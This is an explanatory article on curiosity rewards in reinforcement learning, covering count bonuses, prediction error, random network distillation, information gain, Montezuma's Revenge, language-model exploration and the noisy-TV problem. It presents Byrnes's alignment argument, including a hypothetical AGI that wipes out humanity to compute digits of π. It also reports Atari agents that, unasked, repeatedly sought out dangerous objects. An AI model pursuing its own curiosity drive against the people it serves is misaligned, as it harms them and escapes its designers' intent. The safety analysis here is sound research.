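# Curiosity rewards in general AI agents, and proposals to limit them

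## What a curiosity reward is and why learning agents are given one

A curiosity reward is a number that a learning program receives for encountering something new, being surprised or learning something, whether or not this helps with its intended task. The program changes its behaviour to collect more of it. Researchers add such rewards because many tasks give an untrained program almost nothing to learn from, as the score stays at zero until it gets a long series of steps right. A program that also earns points for unfamiliar situations keeps moving through the task and is much more likely to find the reward its designers care about. But the curiosity reward also gives the program a second goal besides the one its designers wanted.

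Curiosity rewards are an idea from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto contrast this with learning from labelled examples, where a supervisor supplies the right answers. A reinforcement learning agent isn't given the right answers, so it has to search for good actions, and the reward for them may come long afterwards.

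### One agent in a corridor

Suppose a simulated robot starts at one end of a corridor that is 20 moves long. At each position it can go left or right. The correct move takes it to the next position, and the wrong one ends the attempt and sends it back to the start. The correct move varies from position to position, and the robot can find it only by trying. It receives 1 point at the far end and 0 everywhere else.

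The rule that gives out these points is the *reward function*. Here it expresses what the designers want done, so the points are *task reward* (much of the literature calls this extrinsic reward). The robot's way of choosing its moves is its *policy*. Its *value function* is its learned estimate of how much future reward a situation or plan will bring. For instance, the position just before the end gives no reward, but it has a high value once the robot has learned that the point is one move away. Agents use these estimates to choose their moves because a reward that comes at the end cannot by itself guide the nineteen moves before it. Some agents also have a *world model*, which is a learned model of what their actions lead to ("left at position 4 leads to position 5") and lets them test a plan before carrying it out. The designers write the reward function, and the agent learns its policy,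 its value function and, if it has one, its world model.

To collect reward, an agent has to repeat actions that have earned reward before (exploiting), but to find those actions it has to try others (exploring). Sutton and Barto point out that an agent that only exploits or only explores will fail at its task, and that mathematicians have studied how to balance the two for decades without settling the question. A common compromise is to take the best action the agent knows most of the time and a random one now and then. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) calls this and similar methods "dithering" and describes them as the most widely used way of exploring.

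In the corridor it fails badly. All the robot's estimates start at zero, so it has nothing to exploit and moves at random. Half of its attempts end at the first move, and about one in a thousand gets past the tenth. The chance of 20 correct moves in a row is one in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, so the robot will need about a million attempts to score its first point. With ten more positions, it would need about a billion. It also learns nothing from its failures, because an attempt that ends at move 19 earns the same zero as one that ends at move 1.

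*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) analyzes almost the same corridor, finds the same exponential growth, and argues that the example is typical of tasks with rare reward, such as the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. *EUBRL* (2025) makes the same point about DeepSea, a standard grid test where dithering may need exponentially many attempts to learn anything meaningful.

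### Paying for new positions

A second rule also gives the robot 0.01 points whenever it enters a position for the first time. In this example, the robot always takes the move with the higher estimate and tosses a coin when the two are equal. After each move, it shifts its estimate for that move halfway towards the sum of the points it just received and the highest estimate at its new position.

At the first position the robot tosses its coin and fails, on average, once before it finds the correct move. It then receives a reward of 0.01, and its estimate for that move rises to 0.005, while the estimate for the wrong move stays at zero. From then on it goes straight to the second position and tosses its coin there instead. The reward for reaching the second position is given only once, so the estimate for the first move shrinks on later visits, but it always stays above zero, and so above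 the estimate for the wrong move. Each of the 20 positions therefore adds about one failed attempt, and the robot should reach the end on about its 21st attempt.

The curiosity reward is attractive because it gives way to the task reward. The point at the end of the corridor raises the robot's estimate of the last move's value. The next attempt passes some of that value back to the move before, and after about twenty more attempts it has reached the first move. By then the corridor has no new positions left, so the small curiosity rewards have stopped and the robot keeps walking for the task reward alone.

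An agent that looks only one move ahead has no reason to head for a new position that takes twelve correct moves to reach. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* uses the term "deep exploration" for exploration that takes into account how present actions affect later chances to learn. A curiosity reward can produce this behavior because the agent's value function carries the reward back to the moves that led to it.

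Experiments on easier tasks show the same gap. In *Implicit Generative Modeling for Efficient Exploration* (2019), agents moved back and forth along a chain of 40 links with a reward of 0.01 at one end and 1 at the other. An agent that explored by taking some actions at random never covered more than 40 per cent of the chain, while one that sought to reduce its uncertainty crossed it in fewer than 15 episodes.

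Corridors and chains are favourable tests of the method, though, because every new position in the corridor is also a step towards the goal. In a building with a thousand side rooms, the same rule would reward the robot for visiting every one. A world much larger than a corridor may never run out of new things, in which case the rewards would continue indefinitely.

Rare reward is also a problem in training language models to reason. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), training typically scores only the final answer, not the steps that lead to it. Several groups have responded with curiosity rewards. *Count Counts* (2025) rewards a model for lines of reasoning it has seldom followed before, and reports significant gains over strong baselines. *CDE* (2025) reports steady improvements in accuracy on hard mathematics problems. *Productive State-Space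 Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a training signal that penalises observations that give the agent no new information. These systems measure novelty and learning in different ways, but they serve the same purpose as the robot's 0.01 points.

### The curiosity drive in Byrnes's picture of the brain

Limits on curiosity matter most for agents far more capable than a robot in a corridor. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has written at length about one such agent, which he calls brain-like AGI. This is an artificial general intelligence that can invent technologies and carry out complex projects, using methods like those of the human brain. Nobody has built one, but he expects it to learn by reinforcement, with a value function, a world model, and a reward function that programmers write.

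Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem* takes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. It produces useless outputs at first and builds its knowledge, plans and value estimates from experience. The *steering subsystem*, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of rules built in by evolution. Among other things, it supplies the learning subsystem with reward, so that pain counts as bad and eating when hungry counts as good. Byrnes calls the built-in components of this reward function *innate drives*. In his account, they explain how a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to talk, although their learning machinery is broadly alike.

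Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic essay by another researcher, calls the theory "far from validated in its details". It does cite some supporting evidence, a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect such complexity there if those regions hold the innate rules. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes names likely opponents, including Steven Pinker and other evolutionary psychologists who think that the cortex comes with specialised modules already in place. This dispute matters less to the argument about curiosity than it might seem to, because engineers can build an agent that starts out knowing nothing whether or not evolution did.

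Byrnes sorts what a steering subsystem might contain partly by whether general intelligence needs it. He argues that general intelligence doesn't need social instincts, since high-functioning sociopaths understand the world and carry out elaborate plans while lacking many of the usual social motives. He lists a curiosity drive, with a question mark, among the things general intelligence may require. If he is right, a team that cares only about capability has a reason to install curiosity but no comparable reason to install kindness.

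He argues for this partly on the grounds that curiosity rewards have seemed essential to good performance in machine learning, and that people appear to be born with something similar. But his main argument is about an agent that has just started learning. An AGI that already knows a great deal and is trying to invent a better solar cell has learned that finding things out tends to help, so it will look for information without a separate reward for doing so. A new agent hasn't learned this yet. Like the robot at the first door, it starts with every estimate at zero, so something in its reward function has to get it moving in a useful direction.

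Byrnes says he doesn't really know what belongs on the list. He is also unsure that curiosity would be enough, since an undirected drive might leave an agent studying the shapes of clouds and ignoring people and technology altogether. He therefore suggests that a young AGI may also need a drive to attend to things like human speech, much as the brainstem seems to direct a newborn's attention to faces.

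A more basic objection is that the argument is about agents that start from scratch, and a designer might not start there. A language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing before it receives its first reward, and an agent built around one could have useful goals from the outset. The results with language models show that curiosity rewards can improve systems that already work reasonably well, but not that a system needs them to become generally intelligent.

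### A reward that depends on the agent's own state

Sutton and Barto describe reward as a number that the environment sends to the agent at each step. A curiosity reward fits this description awkwardly because it depends on what the agent has already encountered. Suppose two robots stand at position 7 of identical corridors and both correctly move to position 8. If only one of them has been there before, it receives nothing and the other receives 0.01, even though their surroundings and behaviour are the same.

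In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes introduces a term for the more usual sort of reward. A "behaviorist" reward depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world, as with points for winning at chess or balancing a pole. Other reward functions also take account of what is going on inside the agent, and he gives curiosity as one of the rare examples in the mainstream literature. (The robot's 0.01 points are a borderline case, since an observer with a full record of its travels could work out the payment. Rewards for surprise are a clearer one. They depend on what the agent's world model predicted, and watching the agent move will not reveal that.)

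Brains seem to use such rewards widely. When a young songbird practises, its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches its memory of an older bird's song, so the same note could produce a different signal in a bird with a different teacher. People can even get a reward by thinking. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a person who realises, an hour late, that a confusing remark was a compliment. A curious agent might do this on a larger scale, spending its time finding ever deeper patterns in a computation it runs internally.

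Byrnes believes that rewards based on behaviour alone will go wrong in a powerful agent, because a penalty for lying is then indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught lying. He puts his hopes in reward functions that depend partly on the agent's thoughts. A curiosity reward is of this kind, but he thinks it makes alignment (giving an AGI the motivations its designers had in mind) harder.

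Byrnes argues in *The technical alignment problem* that an AGI with a drive to satisfy its own curiosity may do so at the expense of things people care about much more. His deliberately extreme example is an AGI so curious about the digits of π that it wipes out humanity and covers the Earth with supercomputers to calculate more of them. If the argument about beginners is right, designers may have to install a drive that they will later wish they had left out. They would then need a way to keep it while it helps the agent learn and limit it when it starts to do harm. Byrnes thinks they can probably turn it off once the agent is intelligent enough, but he has no good answer to how they would safely find out when that is.

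## Rewards for novelty, prediction error and information gain

What a curious agent goes after depends on what exactly its reward pays for. The corridor robot earned its 0.01 points for first visits. Other rules pay for surprise or for learning, and they can send the same agent to different places. Most of them enter the agent's reward in the same way. At each step the agent trains on

r = e + β·i

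where e is the task reward, i is the curiosity reward, and β is a number that sets how much curiosity counts. The methods differ mainly in how they compute i.

### Three boxes

Suppose an agent can open any of three boxes, and each opening shows a red or blue light. The agent has opened box A 100 times and always seen red, and box B only 4 times and always seen blue. It has also opened box C 100 times, and that box shows red or blue at random with equal probability. The lights earn no task reward, so the agent's next choice depends only on curiosity.

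Most of the rules need a prediction. Let the agent start out treating every possible share of red, from none to all, as equally likely (a uniform prior), and let it revise this belief after each opening. Its estimate of the chance of red is then the number of reds plus 1, divided by the number of openings plus 2. That comes to 101/102 for A, 1/6 for B and 1/2 for C. If the boxes carry on as before, the rewards for the next opening are:

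| Reward | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count bonus (1/√N) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Squared prediction error | near 0 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Disagreement among models (variance) | 0.0001 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Expected information gain (nats) | 0.004 | 0.070 | 0.005 |

The rows use different scales, so values can only be compared within a row. A reward for surprise leads the agent to C, where looking again will never improve its guesses. The other rewards lead it to B, the only box it still knows little about.

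### Counting visits

The count bonus is β/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has been in a given state. The likely error in an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as observations come in, so the bonus tracks how wrong the agent's estimates may still be. Opening box B gives a bonus of 0.5 now, 0.45 next time, and 0.1 once the agent has opened it 100 times. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) describes an older algorithm that adds this bonus to its estimate of each action's value. The algorithm has a mathematical limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best possible behaviour.

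That guarantee applies to small worlds where an agent keeps returning to the same states. In a video game hardly any screen appears twice, so almost every count is zero and the bonus is about the same for familiar and unfamiliar places. Bellemare and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. Their program keeps a density model, which assigns a probability to any screen based on the screens seen so far. The program records a new screen's probability before (ρ) and after (ρ′) training the model on it once. The probability rises by a large factor if the screen is unfamiliar and hardly changes if it is familiar.

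To turn that rise into a count, they require the two probabilities to behave like ordinary frequencies, with N̂ sightings out of n̂ before the update and N̂ + 1 out of n̂ + 1 after it. Solving for N̂ gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

and the agent receives 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01). The boxes offer a quick check. The agent has made 204 openings, 4 of them of box B, so a model that simply records frequencies moves from 4/204 to 5/205, and the formula returns exactly 4.

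If the model generalises, a screen that resembles earlier ones can have a positive pseudo-count before the agent has seen it. In the Atari game Freeway, where the player gets a chicken across a busy road, the cars are in different positions at each successful crossing. Even so, the pseudo-count for a crossing was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in line with the true number, although it stayed well below it. According to *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), the method requires that training on a screen never makes that screen look less likely, and that the model learns more slowly over time.

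### Predicting what happens next

Unlike a count, a reward for prediction error requires the agent to understand something about its world, since i is the squared distance between what the agent's world model predicted and what the agent then observed. At box C this is (1 − 1/2)², or 0.25, whichever light comes on. A blue light at box B gives (1/6)², or about 0.03.

*Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tested a bonus for prediction error on 14 Atari games. Agents with the bonus learned significantly faster than agents that explored by occasionally acting at random, but on Q\*bert the bonus lowered the score. The game changed too much for the predictor to keep up, so nearly every state earned about the same bonus.

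Predicting every pixel of the next screen is also wasteful. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No agent can predict where each leaf will be, so it would stay curious about the leaves forever, though they make no difference to it. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the screens before and after an action into two short lists of numbers, the features φ(s) and φ(s′).
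2. An *inverse model* guesses from these features which action the agent took. The program trains the encoder and the inverse model together to make this guess accurate.
3. A *forward model* takes φ(s) and the action, and predicts φ(s′).
4. The agent receives i = (η/2)·‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², where φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η sets the scale.

The second step does the filtering. Moving leaves are no help in working out whether the agent turned left or right, so the encoder has no reason to keep them. (Box C might still get through. If the agent has to tell from the light which box it has just opened, the colour is a useful clue and the features will include it.)

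Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms built in the game Doom, with a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route, it learned to reach the vest every time, while the same learning algorithm without curiosity never did. At 350 steps, the agent succeeded in two thirds of its runs, and a version that predicted raw pixels failed in all of its runs. The differences are large, but each method had only three runs.

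They also trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as its only reward. The agent got through more than 30 per cent of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, perhaps because dying early meant seeing little of the game. When they trained it further on the third level, it reached a spot it couldn't pass. There was nothing new left to see before that spot, so its reward fell almost to zero and it gradually played worse.

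### Predicting a random network

Researchers then found that the features needn't be carefully chosen. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone, in Atari games, Mario, 3D navigation and simulated robotics, and compared several kinds of features. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) summarises the result as showing that features from a neural network with random, untrained weights typically worked as well as any others.

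Random network distillation, or RND, takes this a step further by dropping the question of what happens next. It uses two networks. The first, called the target, has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular. The program trains the second, the predictor, to give the same numbers as the target on the screens the agent visits. The curiosity reward is the predictor's squared error:

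i = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

where f is the target and f̂ is the predictor. The error is small on screens like those the predictor has often trained on and large on unfamiliar ones, so it works much like a visit count. Burda and colleagues checked this with handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, mixed in varying numbers of another digit, and found that its error on new examples of that digit fell as the number in the mix rose.

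The target's answer depends only on the screen in front of the agent, so it is not random like the next light from box C, and the predictor can learn it. After 100 openings, the predictor has trained about 50 times each on box C showing red and box C showing blue, and it predicts the target's answer well for both. It has trained on box B only 4 times, so box B gives the largest reward.

A good enough predictor would copy the target exactly, which would end the reward even in places the agent has never been. Burda and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but report that standard training methods did not generalise that well in their digit experiment. The method therefore relies on limits in what the predictor can learn.

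### Disagreement and information gain

Another way to avoid rewarding randomness is to train several world models on the same experience, each starting from different random weights, and reward the agent for the variance of their predictions. Where data are scarce, their predictions differ. At box C, all the models learn that the chance of red is about one half, so their predictions are similar even though none of them can predict the light.

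For box C, the variance of the next light under the agent's beliefs is 0.25, of which 0.2476 comes from the box's own randomness and only 0.0024 from the agent's doubt about the true share of red. A reward for prediction error includes the whole variance, while a reward for disagreement includes only the part that comes from doubt. Burda and colleagues point out that RND is closely related to disagreement, because under certain assumptions its error estimates how much an ensemble of networks would disagree about a quantity that is always zero.

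*Information gain* measures learning directly, as the distance between the agent's beliefs before and after an observation. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(new ‖ old) = ∫ new(θ) · ln[new(θ)/old(θ)] dθ

where θ stands for whatever the agent is unsure of, such as the share of red in a box. It is zero if the observation changed nothing, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Another blue light at box B would be worth only 0.016 nats, because the agent half expects the box to be always blue. A first red light would force a large revision, worth 0.34 nats. The agent puts the chances of these at 5/6 and 1/6, which gives the expected 0.070 in the table. Either light at box C is worth 0.005. *Combining Counterfactual Regret Minimization with Information Gain to Solve Extensive Games* (2021) expresses the same idea as a fall in the entropy, or spread, of the agent's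 beliefs.

Information gain is much harder to compute for a neural network with thousands of weights. *VIME* (2016), by Rein Houthooft and colleagues, gives the agent a world model that represents each weight as a bell curve, with a mean and a spread, instead of a single number. After each move, the program updates the curves and adds η·KL(new ‖ old) to the task reward, where η sets the strength of the curiosity reward. *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (2018) explains that treating the curves as independent lets the program approximate the KL divergence with a single step of calculation.

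*VIME* reports significantly better results than simple exploration rules on a range of simulated control tasks. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) reran the comparison on three tasks. Agents that explored by adding random noise rarely reached the goal, and VIME did much better. Using a world model with better estimates of its own uncertainty improved exploration considerably further, because an agent needs a fair idea of what it doesn't know in order to seek it out.

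The count bonus and information gain are both highest for box B, but information gain shrinks faster as the agent reopens a box. The agent has opened box C 25 times as often as box B, so box C's count bonus is a fifth of box B's, and its information gain is about a fourteenth. Bellemare and colleagues proved that information gain never exceeds 1/N̂, and they cite an earlier result that no bonus shrinking this fast can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent stops exploring too soon. A designer who wants curiosity to fade might see that speed as an advantage, but the agent will sometimes settle for a worse option than it could have found.

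### Empowerment and entropy bonuses

Researchers often list two other rewards alongside these that pay for something different. *Empowerment* is the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of action can carry about what happens next:

i(s) = max I(action; next state)

where I is mutual information and the maximum is over ways of choosing actions. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, describe it as a reward for being where the available actions have diverse and predictable outcomes. A room containing boxes A and B lets the agent turn on a red or a blue light at will, which is worth ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A room with only box C is worth nothing. An agent that knows all the boxes perfectly has no more information to gain from them, but it still has a reason to stay in the first room. Empowerment pays for control, and learning everything about the world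 doesn't use it up.

An *entropy bonus* pays the agent for being unpredictable in its own choices:

i = −Σ π(a) · ln π(a)

where π(a) is the probability that it takes action a. Choosing among the three boxes at random earns ln 3, or 1.10 nats, every time, whatever is in them. Always opening the same box earns nothing, even if it shows something new on each occasion.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) groups entropy bonuses with counts, prediction error and information gain because all of them push an agent towards experience it might learn from. It classes empowerment separately, since empowerment also depends on how good the agent's physical situation is. This grouping makes sense as an account of why designers add these rewards. For limiting curiosity, it matters more whether a reward shrinks as the agent learns, and an entropy bonus doesn't. Lidayan and colleagues also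 warn that a large entropy bonus can hinder exploration, because an agent that acts too randomly is unlikely to get anywhere new.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from the 1980s, made curiosity rewards famous. Its first level is an underground complex of 24 rooms, where the player collects keys and avoids traps. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even with perfect play. Burda and colleagues note that an agent pressing buttons at random gets the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

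In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues tested a bonus based on their pseudo-counts in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which most published agents scored close to zero. They trained a standard agent with and without the bonus. After 50 million frames of play, the agent with the bonus regularly got through 15 rooms, and one run was consistently scoring 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

Burda and colleagues trained RND agents on far more experience, almost 2 billion frames from 128 copies of the game running in parallel. They estimated the value of task reward and curiosity reward separately, and let the curiosity estimate continue past the end of each game, so an agent that died lost only the time it took to get back. RND averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without curiosity and 4,753 for an average human player. In a longer run with a smaller set-up,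 the agent visited all 24 rooms and passed the level once, with a best score of 17,500. Agents trained on curiosity reward alone found more than half of the rooms.

In the same comparison, an agent rewarded for failing to predict the next screen got stuck on randomness that the experimenters had built into the controls. As a result, it averaged only 400 points, fewer than an agent with no curiosity reward.

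RND agents rarely saved the two keys needed to open the last two doors on the level. There are only four keys for six doors, so a player has to leave easier doors shut, even though opening one brings points immediately. The bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points, and the agents did it only by accident. Burda and colleagues conclude that their method handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not long-term plans.

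They also noticed that once an agent had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often interacted with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped in and out between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that such moments are rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach, which keeps the curiosity reward for them high. The designers had not asked for this behavior, which was driven by the curiosity reward.

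### How much the bonuses help in general

The Montezuma scores come from papers that used different learning algorithms and different amounts of training, so it is hard to tell how much curiosity contributed to the progress. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) compared the main bonuses under the same conditions in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. They added each bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, tuned it on Montezuma's Revenge, trained it for 200 million frames, and averaged the results of five runs.

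On Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses clearly helped. Agents with bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points, while an agent that explored only by taking occasional random actions did poorly. But the newer methods had no advantage over the 2016 pseudo-count, which reached 5,000. On five of the six games in the hard set, the bonuses did about as well as random actions, though on one of them, Gravitar, random actions scored much higher.

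Taïga and colleagues also tried games in which exploration isn't difficult, such as Space Invaders. RND and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module only matched random actions, and pseudo-counts did worse on every game except Seaquest. They attribute this to the bonus distorting the reward, since a second goal can only distract an agent that already gets frequent feedback. The fuller version of their study, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), concludes that recent gains on Montezuma's Revenge may come more from changes in the agents' architecture than from better exploration.

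The comparison slightly disadvantaged RND because it left out the separate value estimates and other techniques that had been critical to RND's scores, and allowed only about a tenth of the training. There is also some evidence of broader benefits. When Bellemare and colleagues trained another agent on 60 Atari games, it failed to do even 50 per cent better than random play on 15 of them without their bonus and on 10 with it.

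Still, the benefit seems concentrated in tasks where reward is very rare, and it varies even among those. This weakens Byrnes's point that curiosity rewards have seemed essential in machine learning, since they were essential in only a few games. His main argument, about beginners, doesn't depend on Atari scores, but those scores don't show that leaving out curiosity would hurt performance much on the average task.

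Gruaz and colleagues simulated agents in many artificial worlds to compare six intrinsic rewards, including novelty, surprise, information gain and a version of empowerment. With few exceptions, information gain was best for discovering every state and for building an accurate model, and novelty was best for spreading visits evenly. An agent that combined the two came close to the best result on every measure and also collected task reward very well. However, the ranking of the single rewards varied a lot with the structure of the world. The worlds were also small enough for the agent to keep a table of every state, which no realistic agent can do.

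The weight β is also hard to set, because the right value differs from task to task. Ziki (2025), in *Meta-learning Adaptive Intrinsic Reward Weighting for Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network to adjust β from moment to moment, scoring the network on the total task reward an agent collected during training. On grid puzzles involving keys and doors, agents with an adjustable weight finished with more task reward than agents with a fixed one, including on puzzles the network had not trained on. The tests all came from one family of puzzles, so it is unclear whether the result holds for other tasks.

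### Curiosity rewards for language models

A language model learning to solve mathematics problems has a larger space to explore than any Atari agent, because it builds an answer out of hundreds or thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), with many options for each. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that when accuracy is the only reward, the model tends to improve at first, but then it explores less and its performance levels off or even declines.

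The older bonuses don't carry over easily. According to *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025), plain counts are unsuited to so many possible answers, while RND and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module require extra networks that complicate training at scale. It uses an *elliptical bonus* instead. The language model already represents each answer internally as a list of numbers, φ, and the bonus is

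φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ

where Σ is a matrix that sums up the representations of earlier answers. The bonus is large when an answer points in a direction that earlier ones seldom took. If each distinct answer had a direction entirely to itself, the formula would reduce to about 1/N, so this is a count that works by similarity. It can be used both to pick a varied set of answers from a finished model and to reward variety in training.

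*CDE*, which reported steady gains on hard mathematics problems, rewards a model for answers to which it gave low probability. The bonus is the average of −ln p over the answer's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each token it chose. An answer whose tokens each had a 90 per cent chance gets about 0.11, and one whose tokens each had a 50 per cent chance gets 0.69. Although the method has curiosity in its name, this is closer to an entropy bonus, because it measures how unlikely the model's own choices were, and the model can receive it without learning anything about the world.

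*CDE* also caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the task reward so that it can't dominate training. If a wrong answer scores 0, the cap is also 0, so the answer earns no bonus however original it is. The bonus can then favour unusual correct answers over routine ones, but it can't guide a model that has never found a correct answer. Guiding an agent that has not yet succeeded was the original reason for giving the corridor robot a bonus.

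*Reasoning with Exploration* adds a capped bonus to the credit each token receives, based on the model's entropy, or uncertainty, at that point. Training treats the bonus as a fixed number, so it strengthens choices made under uncertainty without directly pushing the model to become more uncertain. The paper reports substantial improvements, including when the model gets many attempts at each problem, and links them to longer and deeper chains of reasoning.

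*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* lists curiosity as one of five ways to improve exploration. Two of the others work without changing the model's reward: tree search, which branches out from key points in a line of reasoning, and curriculum learning, which trains the model on problems of gradually increasing difficulty.

The reported gains suggest that rewarding variety can help a model whose outputs have become repetitive. But each of these papers evaluates its own method, as the early papers on Montezuma's Revenge did. In Atari games, much of the bonuses' apparent advantage disappeared when researchers tested them all on the same agent.

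## Why rewards for surprise get stuck on noise

Designers reward an agent for prediction error so that it seeks out things it doesn't yet understand. But some things stay unpredictable however long the agent studies them, so it keeps getting rewarded for watching them. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing static and never leaves.

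### The two parts of a prediction error

Suppose a lamp lights up red nine times out of ten and blue otherwise, at random. A new agent gives red a probability of 0.5. Its squared error is, on average,

(0.9 − 0.5)² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25

The 0.16 comes from the agent's ignorance. As the agent watches the lamp, its prediction approaches 0.9 and this part shrinks to zero. The 0.09 comes from the lamp's randomness, and it remains even when the agent's prediction is exactly right.

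An agent rewarded for prediction error earns reward from both *epistemic* uncertainty, which more experience would remove, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which no amount of experience would remove.

Suppose that television static gives the agent a reward of 0.25 per step. An unfamiliar room may give more for a while, so the agent explores it. As the agent learns each room, the reward there drops below 0.25, while the reward from the static stays the same. The more the agent learns, the more rewarding the television becomes compared with everything else, so the agent stays there. Task reward could still draw it away, but designers add curiosity rewards mainly where task reward is rare.

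*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* explains this in terms of entropy. If the agent's reward is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what happened, then even an agent with a perfect world model earns the entropy of the outcome on average, so it will look for the most random thing it can find. Outcomes that aren't truly random have the same effect if the learning algorithm is poor, the model is too small or information is hidden from the agent. For instance, a computer's random number generator follows a fixed rule, but a small network will probably never learn it.

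### A television in a maze

In the same study, the researchers also ran the thought experiment in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received 1 point for reaching the goal. The agent never found the goal without a curiosity reward, but it typically learned to get there every time when it was also rewarded for prediction error.

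The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They tested two versions of the reward, one using features from the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and one using features from a random network, each with and without the television. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently with enough training. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes the agent as learning to switch channels forever, a stronger claim than the researchers made.

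The module's filter is no help against a remote control, because a changed picture shows which button the agent pressed.

The researchers built the maze because they had not noticed the problem in ordinary games. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) later reported a natural case in Bank Heist, an Atari game about robbing banks in a maze. Each time the getaway car leaves the maze and comes back, the banks reappear in random places. An agent with only a curiosity reward kept leaving and re-entering, dropping dynamite that exploded at unpredictable moments. The share of the maze it covered fell sharply, but its score was a misleading measure of exploration because it rose whenever banks happened to appear on top of the car.

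### Paying for learning progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the first researchers to build curious agents, proposed a reward for prediction error in 1991 and a repair for it in the same year. The repair pays for *learning progress*, the rate at which the error is falling. In its simplest form,

i = e(before) − e(after)

where e(before) is the world model's error on an observation, and e(after) is its error on the same observation once it has trained on it. Static should earn next to nothing, since there is nothing in it to learn.

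With so little data, though, the measure is unreliable. The agent has opened box B four times and always found a blue light. Another blue light lowers its estimate for red from 1/6 to 1/7, and the squared error on that light falls by 0.0074. The agent has opened box C, which is random, 100 times. A red light there raises its estimate for red from 51/102 to 52/103, and the squared error on that light falls by 0.0048. The reward from box C is therefore about two thirds of the reward from box B, although its expected information gain is about a fourteenth of box B's. Training on any outcome moves the model slightly towards that outcome, so the error on it falls even if the model gets no better at predicting the next one.

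Averaging the errors helps. In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner gave a robot a version of the reward that compares average errors over a longer period, separately for each region of the robot's experience. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) train a second network to predict how large an error the previous version of the world model would make in a given situation. The agent's reward is the logarithm of this expected error minus the logarithm of the current version's actual error. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, this reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero. Without the averaging, the reward can be negative even though the model has learned something.

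### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues estimate the noise and deduct it. Their network makes two predictions, one of the next observation, ŝ, and one of how far off that prediction will be because of randomness, σ̂². The reward is

i = (s − ŝ)² − η·σ̂²

where s is the actual observation and η sets the size of the deduction (for an image, the program averages over the pixels). To learn σ̂², the network minimises

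(s − ŝ)²/(2σ̂²) + (λ/2)·ln σ̂²

A large σ̂² makes the first term smaller and the second term larger. Predicting a lot of noise therefore lowers the loss only where the network keeps making large errors. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for predicting noise.

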